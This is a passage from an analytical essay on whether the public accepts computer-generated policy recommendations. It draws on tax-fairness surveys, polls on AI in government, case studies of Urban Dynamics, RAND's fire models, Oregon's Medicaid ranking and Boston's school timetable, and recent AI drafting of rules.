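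A similar share preferred to base taxes on how much each person benefits from what the government provides, rather than on how little an extra dollar means to the rich. People who most strongly resisted equalisation were also more likely to choose this principle. Weinzierl concludes that many Americans treat pretax income as at least partly "justly deserved unless proven otherwise". A social welfare function that depends only on what people end up with cannot account for this belief.

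Luck still affects how much tax people want others to pay. In *Preferences for wealth redistribution*, participants were more willing to tax hypothetical people with more than €1 million if their wealth came from luck rather than effort, and a rich family background increased support for taxation even more. Americans asked to set taxes for hypothetical people chose rates that imply an annual tax of about 3 per cent on inherited wealth and 0.8 per cent on savings. These answers are compatible with Weinzierl's, because someone can want to tax a lucky person more heavily without wanting to take away the whole advantage.

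### Who deserves a tax break

Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two people more deserved a $1,000 tax break, or whether both deserved it equally. In one pair, both people earn $50,000 and pay $10,000 in tax. One loves expensive restaurants and travel and always feels short of money, while the other is frugal and has all she needs. In another pair, both earn $30,000 and pay $6,000 in tax. One works 60 hours a week at $10 an hour, and the other works 20 hours at $30 an hour because she prefers more free time.

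| Pair | First person deserves it more | Equally deserving | Second person deserves it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves spending / frugal | 4% | 74% | 22% |
| Works 60 hours / works 20 hours | 43% | 54% | 3% |

A utilitarian should give the money to the person who loves spending, because she would enjoy it more, but only 4 per cent of respondents agreed. The other pair is less clear evidence against utilitarianism. If the value of a dollar depends only on how much a person already has to spend, the two people in that pair are equally deserving, as a small majority said.

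Saez and Stantcheva also asked people to rank four recipients of government benefits by how much they deserved an increase. About 58 per cent gave first place to a disabled person who couldn't work, and 37 per cent to an unemployed person who was looking for work. Hardly anyone chose the other two, who weren't looking for work. All four could have the same income, so an objective based on income alone would miss the distinction that mattered most to respondents.

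The survey was meant to illustrate how researchers could turn public opinion into welfare weights, and its participants weren't a representative sample. Turning the answers into weights also takes judgement. Respondents might favour the person who works 60 hours because she is tired, because they admire effort, or because they assume she has children to support. A machine would need data on their reasons, since each reason would lead to different taxes for people whose situations the survey didn't describe.

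People's views about who deserves their wealth don't always predict whom they want to tax. In a survey experiment about the rich, respondents thought heirs were less deserving of their wealth than managers were of theirs, but they weren't more willing to tax heirs. A system whose objective is built only from ratings of who deserves what could therefore recommend an inheritance tax that the same respondents would oppose.

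### Whether explaining a tax changes people's minds

To study the reasoning behind people's views on income and estate taxes, Stantcheva (2020), in *Understanding Tax Policy*, asked large representative samples of Americans what they knew about these taxes, how they thought people would respond to them, who would gain and lose, and what they considered fair. Support for the taxes was most strongly correlated with views on fairness and the benefits of redistribution, and with broader views of government. Concerns about efficiency, such as whether high earners would work less, played a smaller role.

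Much of the argument among economists about a 73 per cent top tax rate is about how strongly high earners would react to it. If that isn't the public's main concern, proving that the machine estimated the reaction correctly will change few minds.

Stantcheva also ran an experiment to test what would happen if people understood the taxes better, which correlations can't show. She showed randomly chosen respondents a short video about how taxes redistribute money, one about their effect on efficiency, or one that covered both and the trade-off between them (the "Economist treatment"). The redistribution video and the combined one significantly increased support for more progressive taxes, but the efficiency video had no effect.

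The combined video is the best guide for a ministry, because a one-sided explanation may persuade people only as advertising does. The combined video's effect suggests that some people opposed the taxes because they had not considered what the taxes achieve. The efficiency result is harder to interpret, because people may care little about efficiency or may have already believed the video's claims.

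Stantcheva traces the gap between Democrats and Republicans to different values and views of government, rather than different beliefs about the economic costs of taxation. Views of government are easy to overlook when evaluating a computed tax. A model may assume that a dollar of revenue pays for a dollar's worth of benefits, while a citizen expects officials to waste half of it. That citizen is objecting to the policy's effects, even if it sounds like an objection to taxes in general, and the ministry could investigate the concern by auditing its spending.

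A single fact can sometimes change support for a policy more than an explanation of the whole system does. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton, Saez and Stantcheva gave about 4,000 Americans information about inequality and taxes. Most of it barely affected which policies people supported, even when it changed how they saw inequality. The exception was the estate tax, where support doubled when people learned how few leave enough money to owe it. Many opponents had apparently misunderstood whom the tax affected, so if a machine had recommended raising it, a sentence stating that fact could have reduced the resistance.

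### Whether a machine should decide

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich asked 572 people to each assess one of three ways to decide on the EU's budget: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. The participants rated how much say citizens would have, how sound the procedure was, and how good the results would be.

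People thought that politicians alone would give citizens the most say. They rated politicians working with an AI system about the same as politicians alone on procedure and results, but tended to see an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. This fits the distinction between a machine that advises a legislature and one that replaces it. However, the experiment may have missed a modest difference between politicians with and without AI. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 190 people, and a comparison between two groups that small would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time.

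Polls by IE University in Spain seem to show much more enthusiasm. In 2019 a quarter of the Europeans it surveyed favoured letting an AI system make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI system with access to citizens' data. Fifty-one per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were opposed.

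The two polls used different questions, so they don't show that support for rule by machine doubled in two years. An AI system that fills some seats in a parliament has less power than one that runs a country. The 2021 question also included a proposal to have fewer politicians, so people who wanted only that had a reason to say yes. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers at IE, connected the result to a long decline in people's belief in democracy. If he is right, the poll measured dissatisfaction with legislators as much as confidence in AI. The question also left out the AI system's goal, and someone who imagines a neutral expert may withdraw their support on learning that it maximises equality multiplied by productivity.

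More recent answers depend heavily on the task. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About 70 per cent thought AI should play at least a small role in detecting fraud in claims for government benefits, but most thought it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. People may see fraud detection as a search for facts and governing as a choice between values. If so, they would place tax design somewhere between the two, and their answers would depend on whether the question mentioned revenue forecasts or fairness.

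### How much the answers depend on the question

Small changes in wording can produce different majorities. In American surveys in the 1980s, less than a quarter of respondents said the government spent too little on "welfare", but over 60 per cent said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The order of questions matters too. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley found that about 37 per cent of Americans would allow communist reporters to work in the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, apparently because they felt the same rule should apply to both sides. Asking about political corruption before asking about AI legislators could similarly raise support for them.

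People also answer questions about policies they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. A question about a machine's seven-bracket tax schedule would probably get many such answers. Offering "I don't know" as an option helps, and so does asking respondents to work out one person's tax bill before they judge the schedule.

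Even a stable, informed majority can be wrong. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and that 94 per cent did in 2021. In 1958, a machine that recommended repealing the laws against such marriages would have offended nearly everyone. The poll measured this opposition correctly, but the opposition did not justify keeping the laws.

A national majority can also hide the opinions of the people a policy affects most. If a tenth of the population are carers, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 100 of them, and their answers will have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The other 900 would receive a tax cut under the carers' surcharge. A ministry should survey several hundred carers separately and report their answers alongside the national ones.

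### Finding out what people object to

A survey is more useful for diagnosing an objection than for counting objectors. The ministry could describe the carers' surcharge to one random group and slightly different versions to others:

| Change to the description | What much lower opposition would suggest |
|---|---|
| The revenue goes to the poorest carers instead of to everyone else | People objected to who gains |
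| The surcharge falls on people who can't move abroad because they own farmland | People objected to burdening carers, not to taxing those who can't escape |
| A panel of economists recommended the surcharge | People objected to the machine |
| People see the predicted effects, with the arguments for and against | People had misunderstood the policy or not considered its benefits |

With 500 people in each group, a difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The farmland version changes two things at once, because people may also think that landowners are rich, so the survey would also need a version about poor landowners.

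People can understand a prediction without believing it, so opposition that survives an explanation may still rest on a belief about the policy's effects. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 people oppose the surcharge at first, and 700 still oppose it after the explanation. The ministry then asks those 700 whether they believe the predictions, and 250 say they don't. The other 450 accept the predictions and still oppose the surcharge. They reject the objective, so a more accurate model wouldn't change their minds. The 250 might also have a moral objection, but the ministry can't tell until it has given them a reason to trust the forecast, such as the result of a trial.

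The 100 people who changed their minds should be interviewed again some months later to see whether the change lasted. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had disappeared by then. Citizens' panels give people much more time to think than surveys do, and may produce more lasting changes.

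## Four cases in which a computer's recommendation was rejected or regretted

In the following four cases, officials had to decide whether to knock down homes, close fire stations, refuse operations or reschedule children's school days because a calculation favoured doing so. None of the cases concerns taxes, but they involved real decisions, whereas the taxes described in a survey can be hypothetical. People fought over all four, and the disputes left enough evidence to ask which of the six sources of surprise made each recommendation look wrong.

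### Urban Dynamics: demolishing cheap housing to help the poor

In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester tried to explain why American cities kept decaying despite expensive programmes to save them. He counted a city as revived if its businesses grew and its poorer residents moved into better jobs. He changed one policy at a time, ran a simulation and compared the results, rather than combining these aims into one score for a computer to maximise.

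The simulated city has limited land and contains three types of business, three types of housing and three groups of people. Premium homes last about 30 years before they become workers' homes, which last about 50 more before they pass to the poorest group, the "underemployed" (The Harvard Crimson, 1971). Government programmes can also add housing for the underemployed directly, as Bartelet explains in *Slum dynamics*. In a 250-year simulation without intervention, the city grows for about a century and then stagnates as old buildings fill its land.

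Forrester tested four popular programmes: creating jobs for the underemployed, training them, subsidising welfare and education, and building them low-cost homes. According to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, all four brought some short-term improvement and then made conditions worse. Housing made them worse because it used up land where businesses could have created jobs, and attracted people who needed those jobs.

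Suppose a city has 10,000 workers, 8,000 jobs and one vacant site. If it builds low-cost housing there and 2,000 more workers move in, 12,000 people will compete for 8,000 jobs. If a factory that employs 1,000 people opens there instead, 10,000 people will compete for 9,000 jobs. Better job prospects would normally attract newcomers too, but in Forrester's model a shortage of low-cost housing keeps them away. He therefore recommended removing 5 per cent of the underemployed group's housing each year and giving the land to industry, as The Harvard Crimson reported. If none of it were replaced, two-fifths of the group's housing would be gone in ten years.

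Forrester, quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, recalled that city officials and Black residents of inner cities needed three to five hours to understand the argument, grew more hostile throughout, and would have walked out before accepting it if they had been free to leave. He took their eventual acceptance as a sign that they had understood. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown how easily a persuader with plenty of material can change people's minds, so acceptance after hours of presentation by the model's builder is weak evidence that the model was right. *Reason* remarked that readers who already favoured free markets would not be surprised by the conclusions.

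The federal housing department then paid $210,000 for a two-year attempt to validate the model in Lowell, Massachusetts. The department insisted on an advisory committee that included some of Forrester's harshest critics. The modellers complained that the committee lacked the time and the desire to study their methods, while the critics complained about the data and the lack of validation. The two sides never agreed on a test that could have settled whether the model was valid.

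Forrester's defenders argued that the details of his assumptions hardly affected his results, and that critics rejected his work by intuition without showing otherwise. Babcock examined the assumptions in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications* (1972) and identified a bias built into the model. When he adjusted the model to fit urban data, the simulated city's long-run state changed.

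Other criticisms are easy to make without a computer. Detroit has lost so many residents that it has plenty of empty land, so cheap homes there don't crowd out factories. The model also leaves out racism, but a new factory does little for Black residents if its managers won't hire them. And because the model counts all low-income housing together regardless of condition, demolishing a sound flat has the same effect in the model as demolishing a ruin.

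So some of the revulsion came from a doubtful model. The objective was also incomplete, because Forrester judged the policy only by what happened inside the city. A family that leaves after losing its home improves the city's figures even if it ends up somewhere worse. If every city followed the advice, many such families would have nowhere to go.

People may also have been partly mistaken about the effects of low-cost housing. It can take land from employers, and attracting more poor people to a city with too few jobs may not help them. To find out how strong these effects are, somebody would have to compare cities that built low-cost housing with similar cities that didn't, because rerunning Forrester's model can't supply that evidence.

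### RAND's fire models: closing companies where there were most fires

The New York City-RAND Institute, a research partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation, began working with the fire department in 1968, when the number of alarms was rising fast. The city wanted to limit deaths and damage at a cost it could afford. But deaths are too rare to show quickly whether one plan is better than another. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using internal performance measures instead of deaths, such as how long the first fire engine takes to arrive.

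RAND's researchers used simulations and some simple formulas. One formula says that the average distance to a fire is roughly

d = c × √(A / n),

where A is the area of a district, n is the number of fire companies free to respond, and c is a constant that depends on the street layout. The table applies it to two imaginary districts of 10 square miles, with c set at 0.6:

| District | Companies free | Average distance | Distance after one closure | Increase |
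|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 5 | 0.85 miles | 0.95 miles | 530 feet |
| Many companies, none of them out | 20 | 0.42 miles | 0.44 miles | 60 feet |
| Many companies, 12 of them out | 8 | 0.67 miles | 0.72 miles | 240 feet |

Closing a fire company adds the least to the distance engines must travel where companies are close together, as they were in New York's busiest districts. A model could therefore recommend closing companies in the places with the most fires, which sounds absurd to residents.

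In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In the busiest areas it also began sending fewer companies to some alarms, so that more would be free for the next fire. Firefighters opposed the closures, but press coverage was more favorable. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* quotes a New York Times headline: "COMPUTER HELPS FIRE DEPARTMENT!"

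The city made further cuts during the decade, and fire destroyed much of the South Bronx. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), by the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, blames the fires largely on the cuts that RAND and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. The Wallaces obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. A report on the website of UFOA, the fire officers' union, cites their finding that the city generally removed fire companies from areas with many fires. Segregation by Design adds that RAND's data were sparse and biased, and that its estimate of the travel time from Harlem to the South Bronx ignored the river between them.

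The table shows why such errors matter. If an analyst assumes that all 20 companies are free when 12 are usually out, the true effect of a closure is four times the estimate. The right choice also depends on the city's objective, which data on travel times can't settle. Suppose the district with many companies has ten times as many fires as the other. Even if none of its companies are out, a closure there adds 600 feet of total travel for every 530 that a closure in the other district would add. If the city wants similar response times everywhere, it should still close a company in the busy district, but if it wants the fastest response to the average fire, it should close one in the quiet district.

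Wallace and Wallace (1980), in *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the modellers' professional responsibility and competence. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) rejected the criticism in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, replying that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years and were not criticising the paper they claimed to discuss. Decades later, Peter Kolesar, one of the modellers, still regarded the project as an example of successful modelling, and in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (2012) he looked for the reasons it had so much influence. Green and Kolesar point out that other cities adopted many of the same models and policies. This adoption shows that fire departments found the models useful, but a department could find a model useful because it justified savings.

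Writers also disagree about who was responsible. Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* that the fire chief, John O'Hagan, deliberately left poor neighbourhoods short of protection and relied on faulty information from RAND. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, calls Flood's facts false or misleading and his analysis fundamentally flawed. If Flood is right, the recommendation looked wrong partly because the people who commissioned it had another aim.

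The evidence doesn't show how many of the fires the closures caused. Landlords were abandoning buildings, residents were leaving, and fires had been increasing before the city closed any companies. Simply comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with those that kept them can't separate these causes, because the city took companies from places that were already burning. The Wallaces' charge covers several years of cuts, not just the loss of six companies out of 375, which seems too small to explain the destruction. Even a small citywide cut can also greatly reduce fire cover on a few streets. A pilot that recorded fire damage as well as travel times might have revealed the harm before the city made further cuts.

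The fault with the clearest evidence is an incomplete objective, since travel time was only a stand-in for deaths and damage. Given the criticisms of the data, the model probably had errors too, though their effect is uncertain. The residents weren't necessarily right about every closure. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey et al., 1993) describes an analysis for Trenton, New Jersey, which found that the city could have better protection with fewer fire companies. The mayor dropped the plan under political pressure in an election year, so nobody learned whether it would have worked.

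### Oregon's list: a tooth cap ahead of an appendectomy

In 1987 Oregon refused to pay for a transplant for a child who was dying of leukaemia. After a public outcry, the state decided to rank every treatment that Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, might cover. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a public health nurse and a social worker would do the ranking, and the legislature would then decide how far down the list its money could go.

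The objective was to get the most health from a fixed budget. Hadorn explains that the standard method is to divide each treatment's cost by its expected benefit and start with the treatments that have the lowest cost per unit of benefit. Oregon calculated benefit by multiplying the improvement in a patient's health, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the number of years the improvement lasted. In a telephone survey, residents had said how bad they thought various symptoms and disabilities would be, and the commission used their answers to set the scale. Doctors estimated what each treatment achieved.

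David Hadorn, a physician who studied the exercise, published some of the figures in 1991 in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. They include these two treatments:

| Treatment | Cost | Improvement in health | Years it lasts | Cost per year of full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

The 1990 draft list therefore ranked tooth caps slightly above an operation that many patients would die without. Most people thought this was plainly wrong, and the commission withdrew the list.

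The calculation compared the benefits of spending equal amounts of money, but people who laughed at the list were probably comparing one tooth cap with one appendectomy. The cost of one appendectomy pays for about 151 tooth caps, which produce a total of 48 years of full health, compared with 47 from the operation. Whether better teeth for 151 people are worth one life is a serious question, and an official who understood that this was the choice might still have answered no.

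Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis could blame the data. According to CancerNetwork, the commission's chair, an accountant, had expected to finish quickly with the help of a computer until he discovered that most of the figures he needed didn't exist. Errors in estimated benefits also matter more when the benefits are small. If a tooth cap improves health by 0.04 instead of 0.08, its cost per year of full health doubles to $238, and it ranks far below the appendectomy. Reducing the appendectomy's benefit by the same 0.04 would raise its cost per year only from $123 to $129.

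In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues later compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was −0.08 for the 1990 list. That list was supposed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, but its order had almost no relationship to the published estimates.

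Hadorn thought the list would have failed even with better data because it conflicted with the "rule of rescue". This is the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger if a treatment exists, whatever else the money could buy. Even an accurate ranking by cost and benefit will put some cheap, minor treatments above some expensive, life-saving ones, and people will refuse to accept it.

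He was right that better data alone wouldn't resolve the conflict. Oregon began its ranking because the public couldn't bear to let a child die without a transplant, then chose an objective that could easily have ruled out the same transplant. But Oregon's experience doesn't settle whether the rule of rescue is right. A very expensive operation for one child may use money that could have saved several others through better care in pregnancy, and no one can identify those children in advance. After thinking about this, some people would give up the rule, while others would still insist that a doctor must not abandon the patient in front of her.

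The commission then changed its method. According to Coffman's history of the list, the commission ranked broad categories of treatment by public input and its own judgement. Within each category, it considered treatments' effects on health and how well they worked, and used cost only to break ties. Commissioners also moved individual treatments by hand if the treatments' positions seemed unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top and treatment for babies born with little or no brain at the bottom.

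Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between one of the later lists and the published estimates. A method that gave cost a smaller role therefore came closer to the economists' ranking than the original calculation did. This is strong evidence that the 1990 figures were bad, and that the commissioners who overruled them often had good reasons. The finding doesn't refute Hadorn, because the later lists also gave more weight to saving lives.

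The federal government found another fault, and in August 1992 it refused to let Oregon use its plan. According to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), the main reason was that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people and so violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. The original arithmetic shows how this can happen. An operation that saves the life of someone who will then live for 20 years in full health produces 20 units of benefit. If survey respondents rate life in a wheelchair at 0.6, the same operation produces only 12 units for a wheelchair user, so the calculation assigns less value to saving her life. Many respondents had never lived with the disabilities they rated.

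Oregon revised its method again, and the federal government approved the plan in 1993. The legislature could set the budget but not reorder the list. Coffman writes that about 1.5 million people gained coverage through the expansion that the ranking made possible.

Bad figures therefore explain part of the 1990 result. An incomplete objective explains another part, because the formula gave no weight to rescue or to the equal value of disabled people's lives. The federal ruling in effect made equal treatment a constraint that no gain in total health could justify breaking. It is still unsettled whether people would hold to the rule of rescue after reflection, and how much other health they would give up for it.

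### Boston's school day: a better timetable that families refused

Boston's public schools start at different times so that each bus can serve several schools in a morning. The district had set most of these times in 1990 and never kept its promise to rotate them every five years. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8 am, although doctors recommend later starts because teenagers fall asleep late. Route Fifty (2019) reported that 10 per cent of white students started before 8 am, compared with 30 per cent of Black students.

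In *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the optimiser they built for the district. After a public consultation, the district settled on five aims: let more high school students start after 8 am, let fewer young children finish after 4 pm, give priority to schools with many special needs pupils, save money on buses and spend it in classrooms, and share the benefits fairly. The optimiser's objective was a weighted average of measures of such aims, and the district could change the weights to favour one aim over another.

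The model first estimated how many buses any set of start times would need by working out several possible sets of routes for each school and checking which trips one bus could combine. The search then picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding all the others fixed, and repeated this until nothing improved. The result might not be the best possible schedule, because changing many schools' times at once could score higher. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose the one labelled "Optimal".

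The predicted effects were impressive:

| | Old times | Recommended times |
|---|---|---|
| High school students who start before 8 am | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students who finish after 4 pm | 33% | 15% |

Bertsimas and colleagues estimated savings of up to $18 million a year. In *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, Sparks (2019) puts the savings at $20 million and reports that more than half of the students in every racial group would have started school between 8 and 9 am. The School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017.

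*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the plan gave new times to 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools. Start times at seventeen elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. Some young children would have finished school at about 1:15 p.m., and their parents would have had to leave work early or pay for care. A parent's column in the Dorchester Reporter, *The algorithm method is a problem*, called the process top-down and said the district had largely ignored its own survey, in which parents overwhelmingly asked for start times between 8 and 9 a.m.

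About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting, and almost 9,000 people signed a petition. City Council president Michelle Wu said that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Parents planned a demonstration against what they called "an assault on working families", according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. About two weeks after the vote, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. He wrote that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Six months later he had left his post, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

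The aims that Bertsimas and colleagues list don't include limiting disruption. Suppose two similar schools, one starting at 7:30 and the other at 9:30, exchange their times. The schedule's score would stay the same, but every family at both schools would have to rearrange its day. A search with this objective will move a school's start time by two hours for a tiny gain elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) suggests that a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support. Bertsimas and colleagues agree that they could have added the parents' concerns to the objective.

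Fairness is harder to judge. Three civil rights groups, including the Boston NAACP, opposed the plan in the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice's *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, would start before 8 or after 9, the times that parents liked least. This doesn't contradict Sparks's figure, which covers students of all ages. The groups also objected to the district's standard of fairness, which was whether the changes fell equally on each racial group. Parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so the same change would be harder on them.

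Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process instead of the algorithm. He reconsidered after meeting the designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of the parents were white, although only about 15 per cent of families in the school system were white. He came to think that the plan was better for most people, and that those who gained from it had taken little notice of it.

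A photograph of one protest can't show what the other families wanted, and the civil rights groups' statement is a reason to doubt that only privileged parents objected. The district's survey doesn't settle the question either, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. A parent who fights to keep a convenient start time may understand the plan perfectly, but her protest shows only that she would lose from it, not whether it is unfair.

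Some parents were probably mistaken about the schedule's effects, because few could see how the old one disadvantaged other people's children. Parents preferred starts between 8 and 8:30, but the designers' calculations showed that even a slight rise in satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers change the priorities, and Ito thought it would have been extremely useful from the beginning. Still, the best explanation of the revolt is that the aims people had agreed to left out disruption, and they discovered this only when they saw their own school's new start time.

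### Looking for a strange recommendation that worked

These cases aren't a representative sample of computer recommendations, because reporters and historians are more likely to write about a plan that people protest than one that officials doubt at first, then try and keep. Rejecting a plan also prevents anyone from seeing its results. Nobody knows how Boston's teenagers would have done under the proposed school start times, so the records may not show whether people rejected a good plan or a bad one.

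Boston also had a possible success with software from the same researchers. Before it considered new start times, the district used the software to redraw its bus routes, and the new routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. That could easily have seemed too good to be true, and the district removed only 50 buses in the first year. Bertsimas and colleagues report that this saved almost $5 million and that the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The district used the software again the following year.

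In a larger example, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the designers of the Boston plan, in December 2020 to help reset its start times before a state law required later ones. Delarue, Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025) that all 133 schools had new times in 2021 and that the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport.

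The designers had changed their approach after Boston. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a schedule from half an hour to under a minute, according to UVA Darden. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and look through thousands of schedules that were nearly as cheap as the best one. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) adds that officials could see how much each option would disrupt existing routines, which the Boston objective had left out. They chose a schedule with three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, down from as many as 18.

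In a survey of about 27,000 elementary school parents and staff a year later, a majority approved of the changes. The result is encouraging, but the designers evaluated their own work, and circumstances helped them. The law was going to force a change anyway, and schools were teaching online when the district chose the schedule, so families already faced new routines when classrooms reopened. There is also no sign that people ever found the schedule absurd or unfair. Officials had explored the alternatives themselves and could discard a schedule that looked wrong before any parent saw it.

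## AI-drafted rules in government and the reviews they must pass

San Francisco's officials used a computer to search for timetables and then chose one themselves. As of October 2026, most of the AI that governments use in policymaking does simpler tasks, either sorting public comments or writing drafts. People still decide what the policy should be, although a draft can determine more of it than readers notice.

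### Sorting, drafting and recommending

In early 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing water regulation in England and Wales, asked for evidence and received over 50,000 responses. Consult, an AI tool built by the British government, grouped them by theme. This took about two hours and cost £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours on checks, according to Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (2026). That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread more than a small share.

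The government says Consult is at least as accurate as people. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. If each response belongs to one theme, the figures imply that Consult agreed with each group between 60 and 69 per cent of the time on average, which is still more often than the groups agreed with each other.

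Other governments sort text in similar ways. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies commenters by whether they support or oppose a proposed rule. Italian Senate staff use AI to group similar amendments and spot those that may be meant to stall a bill.

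In January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. One employee recalled that the sample he produced seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he also said, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

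According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies in July 2025 to scan their regulations for possible cuts using AI software from Vulcan Technologies, with the aim of reducing regulation by a third. This use of AI comes closer to recommending policy. But a target for the amount of regulation is a crude objective, because a program that pursued it literally would delete a fire-safety rule as readily as a useless form of the same length. The result therefore depends on the officials who review the program's suggestions.

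Some congressional offices also use AI to draft bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, after a staffer left Claude's name on some legislative material, that House rules don't forbid this and each member's office sets its own policy. The drafts then go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into legal text. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* quotes a person who told Politico that the lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, the errors include wrong citations and definitions of "state" that leave out Washington, DC, and tribal nations.

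Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, gave an example from tax law. As TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) recounts, he doubted that AI would know whether a sum of money should be a credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. These words produce very different policies. Suppose Congress wants to help carers with $1,000 each:

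| Form of the $1,000 | Carer who pays 37% on the next dollar | Carer who pays 12% | Carer who owes no income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | $370 | $120 | $0 |
| Ordinary tax credit | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Tax-free grant | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If a drafting tool chooses a tax deduction for carers, the richest carers get the most, and an exclusion works in much the same way. A member of Congress who reads only the summary may never find this out.

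Most of these complaints come from anonymous sources, and none includes an error rate. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. AI can also find human mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged problems in legislation that let online casinos escape about €2 million a month in tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then suggested that parliament use AI to check bills.

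There is no public record of a national government adopting a tax or any other law because an optimiser recommended it. The Federal Reserve's computed interest-rate paths are one input to a committee's discussion, and a school district chose San Francisco's timetable. Neither house of Congress has voted on a bill confirmed to have been written entirely by AI, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Undisclosed cases are possible, since a legislator who proposes a tax rate suggested by a chatbot may not have to tell anyone.

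If a government wanted to enact a strange recommendation, the proposal would still have to pass reviews that officials and judges developed for other purposes.

### Public comments and the courts

An American agency that wants to issue a regulation must generally publish a proposal, invite comments, and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Comments from people outside the agency can expose a wrong model or an incomplete objective. For example, carers could explain that they already turn down shifts, and accountants could describe a loophole. Broughel (2026) notes in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that nearly all of 52 agency offices surveyed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that comments had led to substantive changes in their rules.

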